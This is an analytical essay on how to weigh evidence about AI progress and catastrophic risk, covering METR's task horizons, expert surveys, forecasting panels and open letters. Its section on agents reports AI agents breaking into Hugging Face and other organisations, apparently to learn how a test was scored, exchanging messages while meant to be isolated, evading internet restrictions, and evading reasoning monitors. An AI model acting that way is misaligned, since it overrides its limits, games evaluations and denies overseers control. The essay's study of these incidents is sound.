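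The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, is separate evidence that models are improving across those tests, but it can't show by itself how long a task they can complete. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. In September 2026 Epoch AI put the index's recent growth at about 14 points a year, which would mean a doubling every 4.3 months. This estimate doesn't independently confirm METR's trend, because the rule comes from models that METR had measured, and applying it to the same period gives back something close to that trend.

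Developers' records of their own staff's work are more clearly separate. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the success rate of its agents on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. Fitting a curve like METR's through the two figures for each month gives rough horizons:

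| Chance of success | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The second row extrapolates a long way from two points, but it fits other evidence. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figures for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools and also estimated an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes, compared with about nine minutes for Google. He says estimates based on METR's horizons and the Epoch index are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, and that the gap is growing.

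The kind of task explains much of the gap. METR uses self-contained tasks that a computer can mark, and it times people who are unfamiliar with the project. Its researchers found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole. So an agent may be improving as fast as METR's measurements suggest on well-defined tasks, but more slowly on the work its developers need done.

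METR's latest tests support this distinction. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). It added longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially. But METR's staff judged that none of the new AI evaluations the models designed were useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

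The three publications provide one line of evidence for the four-month figure, and AISI's hacking tests add at most one more. If each line is 75% accurate, as assumed in the solvent example, an undecided listener should be 75% to 90% confident in the figure. Counting the publications separately would raise that to 96%. The weaker claim that the 50% horizon at least doubles every year has two or three lines of evidence, since OpenAI's records also support it. There is less evidence about tasks that agents complete reliably in ordinary work, and it suggests slower growth.

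In August, the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added developers' revenue and how much AI speeds up their work to the evidence behind its forecast of when AI will automate coding, but the forecast changed little.

### Agents that exceed their authority

One confirmed case is enough to show that AI agents sometimes act without authorisation. Counting separate lines of evidence matters more for learning how often and why they do so.

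The best-known case is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, by agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible, so evidence of the break-in does not come from OpenAI alone. In August, OpenAI published a report, as did METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study AI safety. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. It concluded that the attack's main purpose seemed to be finding out how the test was scored.

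The agents were running in OpenAI's own test, so outside investigators must have depended largely on OpenAI's records. The three reports are therefore not three independent lines of evidence about the agents' reasoning. Several readers can correct one another's misreadings, but all of them would miss anything the records left out. Hugging Face's logs are a separate source on what happened to its systems, though they would be little help in explaining why.

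The table compares this attack with three other cases from 2026. Anadolu Agency reported the Anthropic case in July. In September, Press Trust of India reported the incident during OpenAI's training, and The Next Web reported AISI's results.

| Developer of the agents | Setting | What the agents did | Who described it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Test of hacking skills | Broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI, METR, Redwood Research, Hugging Face |
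| Anthropic | Misconfigured tests, from April | Broke into three real organisations | Anthropic |
| OpenAI | Training run | Evaded internet restrictions and consulted an outside chatbot | OpenAI |
| OpenAI | AISI's simulation, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards off | Attacked targets outside the task in 29% of runs | AISI |

An outsider should also ask who built each test. If one contractor had set up both OpenAI's and Anthropic's hacking tests, a single configuration mistake could explain the results in the first two rows, so they should count as one line of evidence. An outsider who can't find out should do the count both ways, once with the rows as one line and once as two.

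Bad configuration could also explain the agents' behaviour. Someone had asked them to hack, and the limits may have been unclear or easy to cross by accident. Another break-in during a hacking test would not tell us much about whether configuration was the cause. The incident during training is more useful because the agent got round a restriction. AISI's simulation is also useful because AISI, not the developer, chose the targets and counted the runs. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol made such attacks in 6% of runs, so the rate depends strongly on the model. But the 29% rate comes from one simulated setting without the usual safeguards, and the rate in ordinary use could be much lower.

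All the tests might mislead in the same direction if models behave better when they recognise that they are being tested. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Incidents outside the tests are a partial check on the results, but only when somebody notices them.

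What the developers disclosed is probably true, because it embarrassed them. But readers can't use a table of disclosures to rank developers. Meta, for instance, said in September that it had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, but outsiders can learn little from that about what its agents did. A company missing from the table may have safer agents, or it may have looked less carefully or disclosed less.

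Three lines of evidence support the claim that agents sometimes exceed their authority: OpenAI's incidents, Anthropic's incidents and AISI's simulation. If the same faulty set-up lay behind both companies' hacking tests, the first two count as one. At most one line of evidence shows how often agents exceed their authority.

### Arguments that the damage could be permanent

Experts who fear an irrecoverable catastrophe usually give one of three arguments. The first is that developers may build a very capable system whose goals differ from what they intended, and be unable to correct it or shut it down. The second is that a person or government may use AI to do enormous harm, for example with a biological weapon or by making a dictatorship impossible to overthrow. The third is that companies and countries may race one another and neglect precautions that each would like to take.

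Each argument needs several premises, and some premises appear in all of them.

| Premise | Arguments that need it | Experimental support |
|---|---|---|
| AI becomes much more capable than today's systems | All, though some misuse may need less | Strong growth on well-defined tasks, weaker results on judgment |
| AI gains enough access to cause great harm | All | Break-ins during tests |
| Safeguards fail | All | Some failures in tests and training |
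| A system pursues goals its developers did not intend | Misaligned goals | Unauthorised actions, but no sign of lasting hostile goals |
| Someone with harmful aims can use the system | Misuse | Tests of help with biology and hacking |
| Developers can't afford to slow down | Competitive pressure | None, only statements and conduct |
| Nobody can repair the damage | All | None |

Competitive pressure makes safeguards more likely to fail, but some system or person still has to cause the harm. The three arguments therefore describe two ways for the harm to happen and one reason to expect poor precautions.

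Experiments give some support to the premise about misuse. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* describes tests in which people without expertise were almost five times as likely to write workable laboratory plans for recovering a virus with help from AI models as with the internet alone. In AISI's simulated attacks on small company networks, Mythos Preview completed one exercise in 6 of 10 attempts and a harder one in 3 of 10. These networks had no active defenders, and the attackers already had initial access. The tests show that AI can help with steps towards serious harm, but these steps fall far short of an unrecoverable catastrophe.

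The argument from misaligned goals often relies on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. Anthropic says that today's models occasionally act against their developers' intentions. It explains that if such models build the next generation, these faults may become more common and harder to understand each time, until people can no longer correct them. Anthropic also allows that well-behaved models might find solutions people have missed, or be wise enough to stop. It says that how alignment (getting AI systems to have the goals their developers intend) will turn out is among the things it is least certain about.

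There is evidence for an early stage of this process. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR studied internal data at Anthropic from August to October. On the company's own index, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI but stressed that this estimate is very uncertain. The index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the gain. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgment. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

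The evidence for competitive pressure is what developers say and do. Anthropic writes that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. It expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. This is useful evidence of how one competitor sees its position, but it also gives the company an excuse to continue. Infobae points out that METR's findings came after Anthropic's chief executive had called for a slower pace, but most of the acceleration METR measured happened before his call, so it doesn't show that he broke his word.

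Some invented figures show why shared premises matter. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI becomes capable enough for any of the three arguments to apply, and that if it does, each argument has a separate 20% chance of proving right. The probability that at least one proves right is then 24%. Someone who overlooked the shared premise and gave each argument an independent 10% chance would arrive at nearly the same figure, 27%. But if new evidence showed that AI would never become capable enough, the probability should fall to zero, while someone who took that evidence to refute only one argument would still put it at 19%. If the shared premise turned out to be true, the probability should rise to 49%.

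The misuse tests and the agent incidents are two lines of evidence that AI could contribute to serious harm. No experiments support the claim that AI could lead to a catastrophe beyond recovery. That claim rests on arguments that share most of their premises, so it is reasonable to count them as one line of evidence, or as two if one accepts misuse with existing technology as a separate route. Having so few independent lines doesn't make the catastrophe unlikely, and nobody could test the last premise without causing it.

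### What the sceptics rely on

The best-known doubts about AI's progress concern large language models, which learn by predicting text. In September 2026, Alliancy reported that the computer scientist Yann LeCun considers these models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. That month, Expansión reported that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed a claim that GPT-6 Astra had reached artificial general intelligence.

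LeCun and Marcus have both long argued that language models lack a dependable understanding of how the world works and that making the models larger won't supply it. LeCun wants systems that learn to predict the physical world, while Marcus wants to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. But if larger language models, or systems built around them, acquired that understanding, both would be wrong for the same reason. Their shared view of language models' prospects therefore counts as one independent line of evidence, or a little more.

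Their argument also applies to only part of the case for concern. If LeCun is right, human-level AI will need a different design, but it could still be dangerous once built. That is more a reason to expect human-level AI later than to expect it to be safe. His doubt has even less bearing on the virus-planning tests, which used existing models.

Naam relies on separate evidence from OpenAI and Google, whose staff gave agents real work. He argues that METR's tasks are tidier than real ones, so he could be right even if there were no limit to what language models can learn. But both companies chose what to publish, and the success rate depends on which tasks their staff gave the agents. He also relies most on the 80% success level, while the same OpenAI figures show much faster growth at 50%.

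METR's November tests of judgment are another separate source of doubt, though the same update reports continued exponential growth. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review, according to Newsroom America, that he wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. His comment doesn't count as an additional test. Since METR also supplied the measurements behind the four-month figure, a general fault in how it tests models would weaken the sceptics' case as well as the forecasters'.

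Anthropic has some contrary evidence on judgment. Its researchers took 129 moments when a staff member had steered a research session in an unhelpful direction, and asked models to suggest a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, rated the suggestion from Anthropic's best model above the person's choice in 51% of cases in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But in 127 other cases where the person had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. Anthropic chose the cases and its own model judged the answers, so the company's choices affected every step.

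The sceptics therefore have about three lines of evidence that AI's abilities are less general or reliable than the headline trend suggests: an argument about language models, records of ordinary work, and tests of judgment. The last two could be counted as one finding, that agents do worse on tasks that aren't clearly defined. None of the three shows that a more capable system would be safe.

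## Assess surveys, panels and open letters on AI risk

Few outsiders will trace METR's measurements through the publications that rely on them. They are more likely to hear that half of AI researchers see a serious risk of catastrophe, or that employees of the leading companies have signed a letter. Such statements combine many people's opinions, and how much weight the agreement deserves depends on how those opinions were combined.

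Five recent examples cover the main kinds of source. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published by AI Impacts in September 2026, reports a survey of people who had published at leading AI venues. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members regularly make forecasts about AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, synthesizes existing research. The United Nations General Assembly created its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Staff of AI laboratories signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026.

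| Body | How people came to take part | Private individual answers | Employers and funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | Organisers wrote to every author they could reach at six venues | Yes | Many universities and companies; grants pay for the survey |
| FRI's panel | FRI recruited experts and people with strong forecasting records | Yes | Varied employers; grants pay for the panel |
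| *International AI Safety Report* | Bengio led a group of writers, with advisers whom governments nominated | No, a joint text | Varied employers; a British government institute and Mila supply the secretariat |
| UN panel | The Secretary-General proposed members and the General Assembly appointed them | No, a joint text | Members' own employers; UN support |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | People chose to sign | No, a common text | AI laboratories |

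### What a survey of researchers can show

AI Impacts asked researchers how likely it is that future advances in AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the average answer to the general version of the question was 18.3%, and the median was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. Across three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

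The researchers answered in December 2024, before the attack on Hugging Face and the other incidents of 2026. Their answers are therefore separate from this year's warnings but also out of date.

The organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses, and about 10% of the recipients replied. The analysis covers 1,580 of them. Worried researchers may have been more likely to reply. If only 25% of all researchers would really say 10% or more, worried researchers would have had to be about three times as likely to reply as the rest to produce the observed 51%.

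AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the 2023 round gives good reasons to doubt a distortion that large. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and the organisers paid respondents $50 each. About 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey. Only 10% said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. People who had thought little or very little about the subject had the same median answer as everyone else, 5%.

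People who chose to attend a discussion of AI risk gave very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on the audience at a Harvard event, whose median answer to an adapted version of the same question was in the 40–60% range before the event. Changes in the wording and two more years of AI progress may explain some of the difference, but self-selection probably explains much of it.

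The answers of people who had hardly thought about the subject make it unlikely that activists produced the result, but they also make the survey weaker evidence about the risk itself. A researcher who says the topic "has come up in conversation a few times" hasn't examined the arguments independently of her colleagues, and her estimate of 5% may be little more than the field's conventional way of saying "unlikely, but possible". Although each person answered alone, hundreds may have drawn on the same conversations.

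A number can spread without anybody assessing it. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers the survey's question. The models' answers converged on 10%, while human experts' answers range from 0% to 100%. Kauk warns that the models' answers are not independent judgments, since they probably reflect training data that includes published polls of experts. If researchers consult such models before answering the next survey, its results will partly repeat those of the last one.

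The wording of a question also changes the answers. According to Portfolio, the 2024 respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the organisers asked when machines could take over every occupation, the date was 2098. AI Impacts reports that Karger and colleagues (2023) at FRI found an even larger effect on estimates of extinction. Some participants read about unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, before answering in the form "1 in X", and their estimates were nearly a million times lower. AI Impacts replies that nobody else seems to have replicated this, and that someone who really meant 0.0001% would have entered 0% or 1%, not 5%. That is a fair reply about the typical answer, but the difference between 5% and 10% still shouldn't be treated as a measurement.

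The survey is much stronger evidence about opinion than about risk. AI Impacts argues that people often assumed nobody working in AI worries about extinction, and the survey shows they were wrong. That conclusion holds even if the respondents didn't form their views independently. The survey also shows that researchers disagree about what to do. When asked which global pace of development would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one.

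There is more agreement about safety research. In the 2024 round, 72% wanted more of it. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) found 68% in its own survey of machine-learning researchers and cites 47% for 2016. Its respondents were, on average, moderately familiar with AI safety. But the question was broad enough to cover ordinary reliability, so someone who thinks the idea of AI causing extinction is absurd could still have said yes.

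Questions about priorities give a different impression from questions about probability. Portfolio describes a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern, though AI Impacts puts that survey's response rate at 4%. The two kinds of answer are compatible, since a person can put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and still worry more about fake news. In the 2024 round, 83% of respondents found the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals.

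News outlets also run quicker polls. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online in October 2026 and that almost 40% wanted to slow the most advanced systems. With so few respondents, the margin of error would be about nine points either way even if the sample had been random.

### Forecasts that somebody can score

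FRI collects specific numerical forecasts from experts, experienced forecasters and the public, then measures their accuracy over time, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article. Unlike a one-off opinion survey, FRI's panel can eventually show an outsider which members to trust and whether they make the same mistakes.

The first results suggest that forecasters underestimate AI progress. In a 2022 tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), AI experts gave an 8.6% chance that a computer would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on other questions, gave 2.3%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. In 2026 FRI wrote in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert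 is substantially underestimating progress.

Answers on the panel also vary widely. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), one quarter of the experts in a 2025 round gave an 81% chance that AI will solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, while another quarter gave 30%. This spread is reassuring in one respect, because members who copied one another would have given similar answers, but it also means that many of them must be badly wrong.

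Some of the panel's questions ask members to predict the panel's own judgments. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, FRI corrected a report after criticism because it had presented 23% as the probability that AI would progress rapidly by 2030. FRI had actually asked members to predict the share of the panel that would choose the "rapid" scenario as the best description of 2030, and their average answer was 23%. A predicted share differs from a probability, since a member who is certain that exactly 23% of the panel will choose that scenario gives no chance that most of them will.

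The same caution applies to the June 2026 results. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median forecast of an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If they do, the median year is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The closeness of these medians adds little evidence, because both groups have read the same published research and are predicting the same panel's verdict. FRI chose to rely on a panel because no instrument detects general intelligence. But if the panellists share a mistaken idea of what it is, that idea will affect both the forecasts and the verdict used to score them.

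Other organisers use the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and answer again. Only the first round shows how far the experts agreed without influencing one another. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a three-round Delphi study with 272 experts in late 2025. They judged that, if AI development continues as usual, 18 of 24 risks each have more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. The study counted a loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic, so these outcomes could fall far short of extinction.

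The 18 risks can overlap. The list includes dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, and cyberattacks, and a single disaster could involve all three. If each risk had a 10% probability, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent, but only 10% if they overlapped completely. Treating the categories as independent is as misleading as treating experts who read the same study as independent sources.

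### Reports in a panel's name

The *International AI Safety Report* has many expert contributors, but according to its disclaimer, the text doesn't necessarily represent the views of the Chair, any particular contributor, or the governments that supported it. The Chair has ultimate responsibility for it. An outsider should therefore treat the report as one careful review rather than count each contributor as a vote for its conclusions. Its value depends on the studies it covers.

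Some of those studies are connected to the people who produced the report. AISI provides part of the secretariat and runs the hacking tests that may be the only independent check on METR's trend. If the report cites those tests and a reader finds the same results on AISI's website, the two count as one source. The other part of the secretariat comes from Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded. Institutions that test for dangers may share a view of which dangers deserve testing. This doesn't suggest that anyone distorted the evidence, and a government institute has less to gain from sales than a company does.

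The UN panel will have the same limitation, because its task is also to assess existing research. Its founding document, General Assembly resolution 79/325, requires the Secretary-General to consider balance by region and gender, and allows no more than two of the 40 members to have the same nationality. Members must also have outstanding expertise and together cover several disciplines. No more than two may share an affiliation, none may work for the UN, and each must disclose financial, professional or personal conflicts of interest.

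| Rule | What it secures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Balance by region and gender | Wider acceptance, and perhaps questions that others would miss | Whether members rely on the same data |
| At most two members of one nationality | No country dominates | Whether members trained at the same universities |
| At most two members of one affiliation | At least 20 employers | Whether one funder supports most of the members |
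| No UN employees | Some distance from the body that receives the reports | Whether governments influence nominations |
| Disclosure of conflicts | Payments that outsiders might otherwise miss | Whether members with conflicts should take part |
| Expertise in several disciplines | Different methods | Whether those methods start from the same studies |

Of these rules, only the limit on affiliations sets a numerical cap on members' institutional ties. If every affiliation appeared twice, the most the rule allows, the concentration by employer would be 0.05, where 1 means a single employer. The resolution sets no limit for funders. All 40 members could depend on one foundation, giving a concentration by funder of 1, and the panel would still comply if they disclosed it.

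The rules on region and gender mainly secure legitimacy, which is people's reasonable acceptance that a body has the right to advise them. If all 40 members came from three rich countries, other governments could fairly ask why those three should describe the risks for everyone, and might ignore even a correct report. People who will bear the consequences of a decision also have a claim to take part in it, whether or not their participation makes the panel more accurate.

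A panel's legitimacy doesn't depend on its members having independent opinions. Forty people from 40 countries who had all read the *International AI Safety Report* could produce a legitimate report that added little to it. Independence doesn't guarantee legitimacy either, because if 40 independent specialists all came from one country, other countries might have no reason to accept even an excellent report as theirs. The UN panel's own legitimacy is incomplete. The General Assembly approved its members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, but the United States, where the companies with the most advanced models are based, voted against.

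The rules on region could also improve the panel's knowledge, as philosophers who defend social diversity would expect. A member who has worked in a country with few fact-checkers may notice dangers from false information that colleagues in London have missed. Outsiders can check the panel's reports for signs of this, such as a risk that earlier reviews left out.

### Letters and interviews from inside the companies

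An open letter shows how many people were willing to sign it, but not how many agree with its claims. If 250 of a company's 5,000 employees sign, perhaps only those 250 agree, or perhaps everyone agrees but the other 95% fear for their jobs or never saw the letter. Later signatories may also see who has already signed, which could lead to an information cascade.

Signatories are nevertheless informative when they speak against their employer's interest. A laboratory employee who calls for slower development risks income and friendships, so their signature is better evidence than the same opinion from someone with nothing to lose. The letter *Pacing the Frontier* came out in July. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that on 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for a slower pace, and that Sam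 Altman of OpenAI agreed. Employees who sign a similar letter now are partly repeating their employers' stated position, so their signatures would be weaker evidence than those from July.

Employers' interests are also less clear than those of a solvent manufacturer, because a warning that a product may become dangerously powerful can also advertise it. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encourages people to be suspicious of what she says, because the laboratory pays her.

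Phuong is one of twelve current and former laboratory employees in a series of video interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research, which had released 12 of its 22 interviews at the time of the report. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10% or more. Palisade acknowledges that the interviewers found people through their own contacts, that those who agreed were mostly people with something to say, and that members of safety teams are over-represented. The interviews are useful for learning what reasons insiders give, but the sample is too skewed for an average of their estimates to be useful.

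People who remain at a company have also selected themselves. Nanda says he would leave if he didn't believe his work reduces the risk. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight. If the most worried employees resign and the least worried never join a safety team, neither the remaining staff nor the safety team will represent the company's original range of opinion.

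### Which differences among experts predict their views

AI experts' views differ by demographic group. In a 2025 Pew Research Center report, 56% of the American AI experts surveyed expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, including 63% of the men and 36% of the women. If the underlying attitudes follow a bell curve, the gap is about 0.7 standard deviations, which is large enough for the mix of men and women to affect a panel's verdict. With equal numbers of men and women, the survey's overall figure would have been about 50%.

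But the question was a broad one about AI's effect on a country, like the questions about risks to society on which male and female toxicologists disagreed. Estimates of extinction show a different pattern. AI Impacts found in 2023 that women generally expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. Women also took part at only about 66% of the overall rate. Since they made up about a tenth of those invited, correcting for this would raise their share of the answers from about 7% to 10%. If women's average estimate were 6 points below men's, the correction would lower the overall average by just 0.2 points.

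*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that most groups replied at similar rates, but people who had studied for their first degree in Asia replied at 84% of the overall rate. Those who did reply expected human-level machines sooner and gave higher median estimates of extinction or disempowerment. If more people from this group had replied, the survey's results would have been slightly more alarming. This matters because critics sometimes suggest that fear of extinction is distinctively Western.

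Professional differences seem larger, although researchers have measured them in different ways.

| Comparison | Finding |
|---|---|
| Experts who study AI risk and superforecasters, FRI's 2022 tournament | Median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 of 3% and 0.38% |
| Men and women among American AI experts, Pew | 63% and 36% expect a positive effect |
| First degree in Asia and elsewhere, AI Impacts | Higher estimates of extinction from the Asian group |
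| Much and little earlier thought, AI Impacts | Similar estimates, somewhat higher with more thought |
| Experts and the public, FRI's panel | The public expected less progress in 71% of forecasts |

The experts in FRI's tournament put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 about eight times higher than the superforecasters did, and months of debate between the two groups did little to narrow the gap. The experts knew more about AI, while the superforecasters had better forecasting records on other subjects. Some of the experts had probably chosen their field because they were already worried about AI.

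Familiarity with safety research also seems to matter. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Severin Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of opinion, one that AI is a tool humans can control and the other that it is an agent that might escape control. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would find it useful to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The people who worried least were the least familiar with such ideas.

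This could mean that the arguments convince people who learn them, or that worried people seek them out. A one-time survey can't distinguish the two. AI Impacts found only a small difference between respondents who had thought a lot about the subject and those who hadn't, so familiarity with particular safety concepts may matter more than time spent thinking. Both results would be easier to interpret if the organisers had surveyed the same people before and after they read the arguments.

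Views also differ by employer. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from frontier companies and universities. They disagreed about whether AI that improves AI would lead to explosive growth, and the academics were more sceptical. Company researchers may know about unpublished results, but they also have more reason to believe that their work will transform the world. The AI Impacts survey can't settle this, because its organisers think it reached too few people at frontier companies, which publish less and less at the venues it uses to find respondents.

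### The complaint that the field is narrow

Some critics object to the kind of people who study AI catastrophes or to what those people have read. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp make both complaints about the wider study of existential risk. They argue that its most influential approach rests on a moral outlook that doesn't represent humanity as a whole, and that it neglects what other fields have learnt about assessing risk.

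The demographic complaint is strongest on what should count as a catastrophe and who should decide. In the Delphi study, 272 experts rated the risks, although they judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable to them. People who have lost land or political rights to a more powerful group may have a clearer idea of what "permanent and severe disempowerment" would involve than a researcher who has always been secure. If researchers in a field all share one social position, they could define the danger badly without noticing.

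The complaint has less force on narrower questions. Anyone with access to the records can check whether agents broke into Hugging Face, or how long a task they can finish. The measured gaps don't suggest that a more representative survey would show less fear of extinction. Including more women might make the answers less extreme, and including more researchers from Asia would probably raise the estimated risk.

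The complaint about shared sources is harder to answer. In *Mind the Gap!*, Dylan Roytburg and Beck Miller (2025) analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences to see whether AI safety researchers work with AI ethics researchers. Safety researchers concentrate on very capable systems, while ethics researchers concentrate on present harms such as bias. More than 80% of collaborations stayed within one of the two communities, and about 5% of papers accounted for over 85% of the links between the two.

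Co-authorship is only a rough sign of dependence, but if members of each community mostly discuss their ideas with one another, agreement within one community is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent people. Agreement between the two communities would be stronger evidence. Both say that alignment needs more investment, but they disagree about what alignment means, so they may not be agreeing on the same claim. Shared meanings are one of Boaz Miller's conditions for trusting a consensus.

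Much of the money for AI safety comes from one foundation, Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. It has long been the field's largest philanthropic funder and has supported both AI Impacts and FRI. The two organisations therefore share a funder, although different people answered their questions. AI companies employ many of the other safety researchers. An outsider would need a full list of grants and salaries to calculate reliably how concentrated the whole field's funding is.

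AI Impacts answers the worry about funders by pointing out that money for such surveys has been easy to find, so it has little reason to please anyone. It also paid respondents about $100,000 in total, which reduces bias. This is a reasonable defence against the charge that it distorted its results, but it doesn't address selection. A foundation that worries about extinction will tend to support people who ask about extinction, however honestly they do so. Respondents might have given different answers to a survey that another funder chose to support.

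Selection can also produce agreement among researchers without bad faith or financial incentives. Suppose 100 of 1,000 young computer scientists worry about AI catastrophe before studying it, and 9% of them enter the safety field, compared with 1% of the other 900. The field then gains nine worried people and nine unworried ones. Before any of them has seen any evidence, half the new members are worried, compared with a tenth of the people the field draws on. The same process can make the people who build AI systems unusually confident that the work is safe, since those who think it dangerous may choose another career.

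The charge of narrowness applies to dismissals of AI risk as well as warnings about it. If a researcher trained in a department where nobody took catastrophe seriously, and has colleagues who all repeat the same joke about killer robots, the researcher's agreement that the fear is silly adds little evidence.

### A scorecard

An outsider can compare collective statements on six measurable features: whether members used separate data, how much their sources overlap, whether they answered privately, how varied their funders and employers are, what their forecasting record is, and what they thought before they joined the field. Prior views matter because people who changed their minds in response to evidence are more informative than people who arrived with their conclusion. The table applies these features to the AI Impacts survey and the *International AI Safety Report*.

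| Feature | AI Impacts survey, 2024 | *International AI Safety Report* |
|---|---|---|
| Separate data | None of its own about AI systems | None of its own; it reviews other people's |
| Source overlap | Not measured: nobody asked respondents what they relied on | Not measured, but readers could trace the references |
| Private answers | Yes, although the 2023 invitation linked to earlier results | None published |
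| Spread of funders and employers | Many employers, too few frontier companies; concentration not measured | Many employers; concentration not measured |
| Forecasting record | Measurable in part, from dated milestones | Cannot be measured without dated forecasts |
| Position before joining the field | Not measured; only how much thought respondents had given the subject | Not measured |

The survey does better on private answers, and the report is easier to trace because of its references. An outsider can't calculate an effective number of experts for either. The rows don't matter equally for every question, so adding them up wouldn't show which source is better. Private answers matter most for finding out what researchers believe. Someone who wants to know whether agents escape their restrictions needs the data and can ignore most of the other rows.

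In successive rounds of the AI Impacts survey of AI researchers, the date by which respondents saw a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task moved from 2061 to 2059, then 2047, then 2042. Well-founded estimates should move later about as often as earlier. Three moves in the same direction could be chance, and the organisers changed the pool of respondents along the way, but the researchers seem to be gradually correcting a shared error.

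Organisers could collect some of the missing information with little extra work. A survey could ask respondents what evidence would change their answers and whether a language model helped produce them. Programmes that train safety researchers could ask newcomers for their estimates of AI risk on the first day and again a year later. The follow-up should include people who have left.
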